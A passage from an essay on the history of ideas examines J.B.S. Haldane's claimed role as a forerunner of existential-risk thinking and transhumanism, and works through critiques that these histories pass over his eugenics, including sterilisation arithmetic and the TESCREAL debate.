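Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, makes the strongest modern claim for Haldane's importance. His book *X-Risk* (2020) traces how people discovered that humanity could go extinct. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from the book, Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with the "first coherent synthesis", around 1930, of ideas including humanity's long-term potential, existential risk, space colonisation, astronomical-scale engineering, transhumanism and the ways civilisations go wrong. He adds that Stapledon developed the synthesis further in *Star Maker* (1937).

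"The Last Judgment" fits this description well, even without Bernal. It contains a survey of risks, a civilisation that fails through complacency, people who redesign their own bodies, and a future that spans the galaxy. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of Moynihan's argument, names three realisations behind modern concern about extinction: that it can happen, that it would matter enormously, and that people may be able to prevent it. Haldane's epilogue also contains all three. He wrote that humanity would escape its end if it could enlarge "the scope of its will" as it had enlarged the reach of its intellect.

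Moynihan also reports Haldane's later warning that if civilisation collapsed and people survived, an advanced civilisation might never arise again. Haldane had become more worried since "Daedalus", where he treated collapse as a delay of a few thousand years.

The word "first" is easier to dispute. In Moynihan's own timeline, the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined in 1844 that humanity might destroy itself, and that an economy might expand beyond the Earth to avoid this. In the 1890s Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that long-term survival required leaving the planet. These writers had already joined two of Haldane's main themes, human extinction and expansion into space. Haldane and Bernal added deliberate biological change. Whether that makes theirs the first coherent synthesis depends on how much a synthesis has to include.

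Other historians of the field leave Haldane out. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) discusses Butler, Wells and Stapledon among the writers of speculative fiction who preceded the field, but not Haldane. Beard and Bronson credit its true foundation to scientists and philosophers working during and shortly after the Second World War, especially those alarmed by nuclear weapons. They base this partly on practical work. The atomic scientists founded a journal, invented the Doomsday Clock and lobbied governments. Haldane has a good claim to a place in the history of the idea, but he wrote about a danger millions of years away and organised nothing to meet it.

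Moynihan also had reason to look for pioneers. He was working with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, and said he wanted to counter suspicious kinds of history by finding cases of clear progress. That doesn't make his choice of Haldane wrong, but movements usually come to claim earlier thinkers as ancestors in this way. Harper (2021) reviewed Moynihan's book critically in *Elites Against Extinction*.

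### From the Extropians to AI safety

The modern field of existential risk grew out of transhumanism. Beard and Torres divide it into three waves. The first formed in the 2000s around an explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian" worldview. The second grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and with longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. The third drew on fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. Beard and Torres warn that the waves overlap and that many researchers have moved between them.

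The same people were involved in several of the institutions. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, both took part in the Extropians' mailing list. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which first aimed to hasten superhuman AI and later turned to making it safe. Bostrom published "Existential Risks" in 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had launched as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that people might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than themselves, and the book brought the subject to a wide public.

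Haldane would be an indirect founder of AI safety by this route if he had founded transhumanism, but there is little evidence that the Extropians used his work, and the later steps do not supply stronger evidence of his influence. These writers most openly acknowledged the influence of other people. Yudkowsky traced his interest to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Bostrom quoted the statistician I. J. Good for the idea, which Good published in 1965, that an intelligent machine might improve itself at runaway speed, and Moynihan also credits Good with it. Bostrom's 2002 paper dated the first man-made existential risk to the first test of an atomic bomb, which left no obvious role for Haldane's 1923 lecture.

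Bostrom knew "Daedalus" by 2005, but his history of transhumanism praised it for its hopes rather than its warnings. A citation of Haldane in the early papers on existential risk, or in Yudkowsky's papers on AI, could document his influence on that work. Neither Moynihan's timeline nor the summary by Hear This Idea mentions one.

Haldane's ideas more plausibly reached scholars of existential risk through fiction. Beard and Torres write that an early taste for speculative stories was a strong personal influence on many of these scholars, and Stapledon's novels probably introduced such readers to some of Haldane's ideas. Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged both men, turned one of Stapledon's inventions into a scientific proposal for surrounding a star with structures that collect its light. Haldane may therefore have helped make a future among the stars seem worth discussing, though his remark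 about Butler's machines would not have reached readers this way.

### Two ways to value a vast future

Haldane and the later field are most alike in their reasons for caring about survival. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at any one time, so every second of delay in settling it would mean losing about 10^14 potential lives.

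He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed. The future he had in mind would last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years. Reducing the risk of never reaching that future by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Haldane's Venusians also judge present events against a galactic future, but they reject adding up individuals' happiness, which Bostrom's argument depends on. The narrator says that "happiness does not summate," meaning that the happiness of ten million people is not a million times the happiness of ten. If the moon had broken up quietly, people on Earth might have lasted a thousand million years instead of 39 million, but the narrator thinks they would have achieved no more. Bostrom's method would count the extra time as an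 enormous gain, with about 25 times as much happy life. The Venusians value what the species does as a single organism, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian values it for the individuals who will live in it.

Existential risks, as Bostrom described them in a 2002 paper, need not involve extinction. He used "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but can never develop into something greater, and "whimper" for one in which an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value. Haldane's contented Earth looks like a crunch long before the moon falls. His Venus, whose inhabitants have no pity or private minds, could well be a whimper, although they consider it a triumph.

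Both ways of reasoning can make people alive today seem to matter very little. The Venusians kill unsuitable children in centrifuges because they think the individual hardly matters. A utilitarian would count each of those deaths as a loss, but a large enough number of future lives could outweigh them. Neither author simply endorsed the conclusion. Haldane had a Venusian state the harshest version, and Bostrom addressed his argument to utilitarians while also considering views that give priority to existing people.

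The connection between the two works is a resemblance. Bostrom credited the idea of counting the lives lost by delay to a 2002 paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković. His own argument depends on adding up separate lives, but Haldane's narrator refuses to do this.

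## The objection that these histories leave out eugenics

Moynihan admires Haldane for seeing that humanity could direct its own evolution. Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, objects that Moynihan's *X-Risk* hides what this would have involved. According to his 2021 review, the word "eugenics" does not appear in the book's 424 pages, and Moynihan calls Haldane's eugenics the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Moynihan also says that Haldane's ectogenesis anticipated the radical feminist Shulamith Firestone, but does not mention that Haldane saw it as a tool of eugenics. Harper thinks the omission was intentional, because Moynihan himself recommends "bioenhancement" near the end of the book.

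The main problem is that readers cannot tell from a phrase like "daring task" that, in Haldane's imagined future, most people would not be allowed to become parents of the next generation. A historian could explain this without using the word "eugenics."

Harper also claims more broadly that human extinction was a "hobbyhorse of the eugenics movement". The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world". R. A. Fisher asked in 1926 whether eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying. Julian Huxley warned in a 1936 lecture that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Most of Harper's examples concern the decline of a nation or a civilisation rather than human extinction, but Huxley's comes close to supporting his claim.

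Haldane is a poor example of this fear, because his interest in eugenics came more from hope than from alarm. In "The Last Judgment" the danger comes from tides and complacency, not bad heredity. In *Heredity and Politics*, Haldane (1938) expected some harmful genes to become more common, but over thousands of years, and told his readers that they "need not worry about the approaching degeneracy of the human species".

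Harper does not think existential-risk researchers are villains. The philosopher Émile Torres claimed in an article that Bostrom's philosophy had all the ingredients for genocide, and Harper calls that article "hyperbolic". He grants that Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist, that Huxley spoke out against Nazi eugenics, and that many eugenicists of their kind thought they were fighting capitalist inequality. He asks only that anyone who claims such people as forerunners reckon with this "complicated legacy".

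### The joke about the eugenic official

A defender of Haldane could start with a passage in "Daedalus" that mocks eugenics. Haldane complained that the average prophet could imagine nothing better than a "eugenic official", part policeman, part priest and part procurer, who would haul people off to mate with partners chosen by a medical board. He thought this showed little originality or knowledge of human nature. Plato had proposed something similar 2,300 years earlier, and the Jesuits' subjects in Paraguay had practised it.

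But Haldane went on to say that "the ends proposed by the eugenist" would probably be attained "in a very different manner", so his joke was about the method. The different manner was ectogenesis, which would let a few selected people supply the eggs and sperm for most of the next generation while everyone else went on marrying whom they liked.

The student is just as condescending about the early eugenicists. He calls them "earnest persons" who had discovered the existence of biology, and says they won the hatred of the classes they "somewhat gratuitously regarded as undesirable parents". There was even a rebellion in Nebraska. Still, he thinks they usefully prepared public opinion for what followed. He says selection as an ectogenetic mother is an honour but not a pleasure, because it requires an unpleasant operation. Without this drawback, he suspects, popular opposition might have defeated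 the "selectionist movement".

The student then makes the most damaging claim, that without ectogenesis civilisation would have collapsed because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Harper quotes this as Haldane's own statement and does not mention the student. That is a mistake, because Haldane did not repeat the claim in his own comments. He also treated its main assumption as an open question in an essay on eugenics and social reform the following year. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, he wrote that nobody could settle in advance how far heredity, rather than environment, explained mental differences between children of different classes.

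Attributing the essay to a student does not clear Haldane of the rest of the charge, though. Immediately after the essay, he raised the prospect of selective breeding in his own voice, without objecting to it. Harper could have made his case from that passage alone.

Haldane's remark that ectogenesis would be "intolerable" under the existing relations between classes and sexes suggests that he did not want the English upper classes of 1923 deciding who should have children. But it is a weaker defence than it appears, because he was criticising those relations, not selection.

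### Reform eugenics

That attitude put Haldane among the supporters of reform eugenics, an often socialist interwar movement that rejected much of the race and class prejudice of earlier eugenics but still aimed to improve human heredity. He had been involved in eugenics since his student days. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* records that he was a founding council member of the Oxford University Eugenics Society in 1913. He also attended lectures by the Oxford zoologist E. S. Goodrich, who taught that every visible characteristic depends on both heredity and environment.

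In the 1924 essay, Haldane praised the Eugenics Education Society for persuading some intelligent people to have more children, but attacked the many members who opposed helping poor children at the expense of the rich. He thought it a curious policy to fight the evils of economic inequality by perpetuating it. Elsewhere he wrote that many things Americans did in the name of eugenics had about as much basis in science as the Inquisition had in the gospels.

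Haldane's future co-author Julian Huxley sounded much more like the student that year. In *Eugenics and heredity* (1924), Huxley listed the "prolificacy of the feeble-minded" and the survival of the weak among the troubles of the modern world. He later became president of the Eugenics Society.

*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* summarises the historian Diane Paul's finding that Haldane took the value of "a socially responsible eugenics" for granted from the 1920s until after the late 1940s. He objected to eugenics that served the existing social order. One biographer says he pointedly refused to attend the international eugenics congress in New York in 1932.

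His record as president of the Genetical Society is less impressive. In 1934 E. C. Richardson, a member and rabbit fancier, wanted the society to rebut Nazi statements about percentages of "Jewish blood". Haldane supported him privately and advised him to propose a motion, but feared that a split in the society would do more harm than a protest would do good. The motion would have let the committee comment on scientific questions about heredity raised in the press, but it failed by ten votes to five.

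### What Haldane would have allowed

Five months after that vote, Haldane went through the options for eugenic policy one by one in a public lecture, *Human Biology and Politics* (Haldane, 1934). He opposed wholesale sterilisation. The operation was trivial for men, but some women would die of it, and he thought a government that risked its citizens' lives in this way would make worse policies easier to adopt. He also distrusted the diagnosis of mental deficiency, citing the physicist Trouton, who did not learn to read until he was 12 but at 17 discovered the law that bears his name. He expected officials to certify poor people as deficient while overlooking rich ones.

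Haldane described the case of John Hill, a sugar-beet labourer in Washington state who had stolen some hams. The judge suspended Hill's prison sentence and suggested a vasectomy, and Hill agreed. The judge had noted that Hill's five children were half starved and mentally "subnormal". Haldane said it had not occurred to the judge that hunger might explain the children's mental condition, or that something was wrong with wages that could not feed five children.

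But Haldane supported sterilisation in other cases. He wanted to legalise voluntary sterilisation for people who carried a seriously harmful dominant gene, which causes a condition even when inherited from only one parent. He called this "an addition to our liberties". He also saw a good case for sterilising the husband when two people born deaf married each other, since 29 per cent of the children of such couples were deaf. He said biologists could legitimately demand that a proportion of "mental defectives" be prevented from having children.

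Some of Haldane's proposals were openly coercive. For couples who had had a child with a recessive condition, he listed as a possibility that the state could "allow or enforce" the sterilisation of one partner, or even force the couple to end their marriage. He expected future experts to enforce standards of reproduction, diet and housing. He also thought in racial terms, saying that a good case could be made for discouraging black people from moving to Europe, and Europeans from moving to tropical Africa, because each would be ill adapted.

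By 1938 Haldane sounded more cautious. He called compulsory sterilisation "a piece of crude Americanism", like Prohibition, and preferred that the government pay for propaganda encouraging people with hereditary blindness and similar conditions to limit their families. He thought that applying the limited knowledge of human heredity too soon would achieve little and discredit genetics. But he had not renounced eugenics, and he hoped that further research would justify using on humans some of the measures that had improved domestic animals.

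### The arithmetic of sterilisation

One of Haldane's strongest objections was that sterilisation would hardly affect most recessive conditions. These appear only in people who inherit the harmful version of a gene from both parents, while people with one copy are healthy carriers.

Suppose that a fraction q of all copies of a gene in the population are the harmful version, and that people choose partners without regard to it. Then q² of people have the condition and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. If nobody with the condition has children, the parents of the next generation are the carriers and the people with no harmful copy. Half of the carriers' copies are harmful, so the new fraction is

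q(1 − q) / [(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)] = q / (1 + q).

Repeating this for n generations gives q / (1 + nq), if new mutations are ignored.

If the harmful gene's frequency, q, is 0.01, one person in 10,000 has the condition and almost 2 per cent are carriers. Only one in a hundred copies of the gene is in someone who would be sterilised. Halving the gene's frequency therefore takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years at 25 years a generation. The number of people with the condition falls faster, because it depends on q², but halving it still takes about 41 generations.

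This fits Haldane's 1938 conclusion that sterilisation would usually have no noticeable effect on recessive conditions in less than thirty or forty generations. According to *Race biology*, H. T. J. Norton had already worked out much of the effect of such selection by 1915, in an appendix to a book on mimicry in butterflies.

Sterilisation would do nothing to prevent the worst diseases. Haldane's example was juvenile amaurotic idiocy, a fatal brain disease for which nearly 1 per cent of Swedes were carriers. No affected child in Europe was known to have lived long enough to become a parent, so sterilising people with the disease would have no effect. Discouraging marriage between cousins would do more good, because cousins are much more likely to carry the same rare gene.

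The argument is much weaker for common genes. In 1924 Fisher calculated that, if mental deficiency was recessive, sterilising the people who had it would cut its incidence by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by over 40 per cent in three. The formula above gives the same results when q is 0.1, meaning that one person in a hundred has the condition. The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's paper during its campaign to legalise voluntary sterilisation.

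Haldane replied that mental deficiency was not one condition. Its causes included birth injuries, infections and many different genes, some dominant and some recessive. He thought stopping everyone classed as defective from having children would reduce the number in the next generation by no more than 20 per cent. That limit is a little higher than Fisher's figure for the first generation. The two men differed more about whether the gain justified the operation and about later generations, in which Haldane expected the recessive genes to remain. Doctors also had doubts. *Defective data* describes a 1930 report by Frank Gill, who ran a Lancashire institution and opposed the campaign's main claim because most people certified as defective had parents who were not.

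An argument that a policy won't work holds only until the technology changes. Haldane knew this, and in 1934 he said the prospects were "far brighter" than his examples suggested. If geneticists could map enough common human genes, they could identify many carriers. He estimated that the initial research would cost £3,000 to £5,000.

Haldane kept returning to eugenics. In 1939 he signed what was later known as the "Geneticists' Manifesto", which held that people's genetic worth could not be fairly compared until society gave them roughly equal opportunities, but also called for conscious selection. In his lecture on the next ten thousand years, given in 1962, almost forty years after "Daedalus", and published in 1963, he discussed cloning outstanding people. An online encyclopedia article, *JBS Haldane*, quotes his joking prediction that "we shall no doubt clone the wrong people (like Hitler)"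 before finding the right path. He expected most clones to come from people aged at least fifty, with exceptions for athletes and dancers.

### What Bostrom says about eugenics

Bostrom's history does discuss eugenics. He describes state programmes in the United States, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and the Nordic countries, and writes that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. Most were mentally disabled, but the victims also included deaf, blind and epileptic people, orphans and the homeless. He also covers the Nazis' murder of millions, and says that supporters of eugenics included "left-leaning social progressives" as well as racists and right-wing ideologues.

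He doesn't name any of these progressives. A few paragraphs earlier, the essay says Haldane saw great benefits in "controlling our own genetics". A few paragraphs later, it describes Julian Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, but doesn't mention that he was also a president of the Eugenics Society. A reader could finish the essay without realising that two of the people it credits with transhumanist ideas belonged to the eugenics movement, which it condemns.

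The omission of Huxley is harder to excuse. Bostrom says the progressives feared that modern society was keeping too many "unfit" people alive, and Huxley wrote almost exactly that in 1924. Haldane would have needed a separate sentence, because he wanted selection but doubted much of the case for alarm.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres made a broader version of the charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, and that the movements' values are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the movements have kept old prejudices about race, class and disability as a result. They also distinguish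 an earlier eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a later one that relies on genetic technology and parents' choices, and regard transhumanism as a continuation of the same project.

James Hughes, the former WTA secretary, and Eli Sennesh had already answered earlier versions of this argument in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They object that it treats a varied set of ideas as a single sinister programme and ignores the long history of those ideas on the left. Haldane's example supports part of that reply. He was a socialist who attacked class prejudice in eugenics, so ideas derived from his would not automatically include that prejudice. But he still wanted eugenics, and in 1934 he was prepared to consider compulsion.

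The argument also needs evidence that later movements inherited ideas from eugenics, and there is little for the Extropians, at least. If some people building AI today are prejudiced about intelligence or disability, critics can show it from what those people say and do, without tracing their ideas back to 1923.

### Choice and coercion

Transhumanists usually answer the charge by saying that they defend individual choice, whereas eugenicists relied on the state. Bostrom writes that transhumanists and their conservative critics both condemn the coercive programmes of the twentieth century. He cites the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argues that parents choosing among possible children should select the one likely to have the best life, but that others may try to persuade them and may not force them. The 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration likewise favours "wide personal choice",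 including in reproduction.

A couple choosing between two embryos to spare their child asthma, one of Bostrom's examples, are doing something importantly different from the American states that forcibly sterilized 64,000 people. The couple are also thinking about their own child, whereas eugenics aims to improve a population.

But choices can be less free than they look. John Hill agreed to a vasectomy, but he gave his consent to a judge who had just suspended his prison sentence. Parents today might face gentler pressure from insurers, doctors or neighbours. If most of them avoided the same conditions in their children, the population would change much as a eugenicist might have wanted. Transhumanists can reply that this is a reason to protect parents from pressure, not to take the choice away.

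The distinction also weakens the case for calling Haldane a founder of transhumanism. In both his own forecast and the student's essay, society makes the choices about heredity that transhumanists would leave to parents. Transhumanists therefore move further from "Daedalus" the more they rely on individual choice to separate themselves from eugenics.

None of this shows that ectogenesis or genetic enhancement is wrong, because an idea with a bad origin can still be sound. Fisher, for example, was devoted to eugenics all his life, yet *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* describes his statistical methods as lastingly influential. People should judge artificial wombs by what they would do for women and children, regardless of why Haldane wanted them.

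A history is different because it is about where ideas came from. Bostrom and Moynihan chose to include Haldane, and selective breeding was central to the future he imagined.
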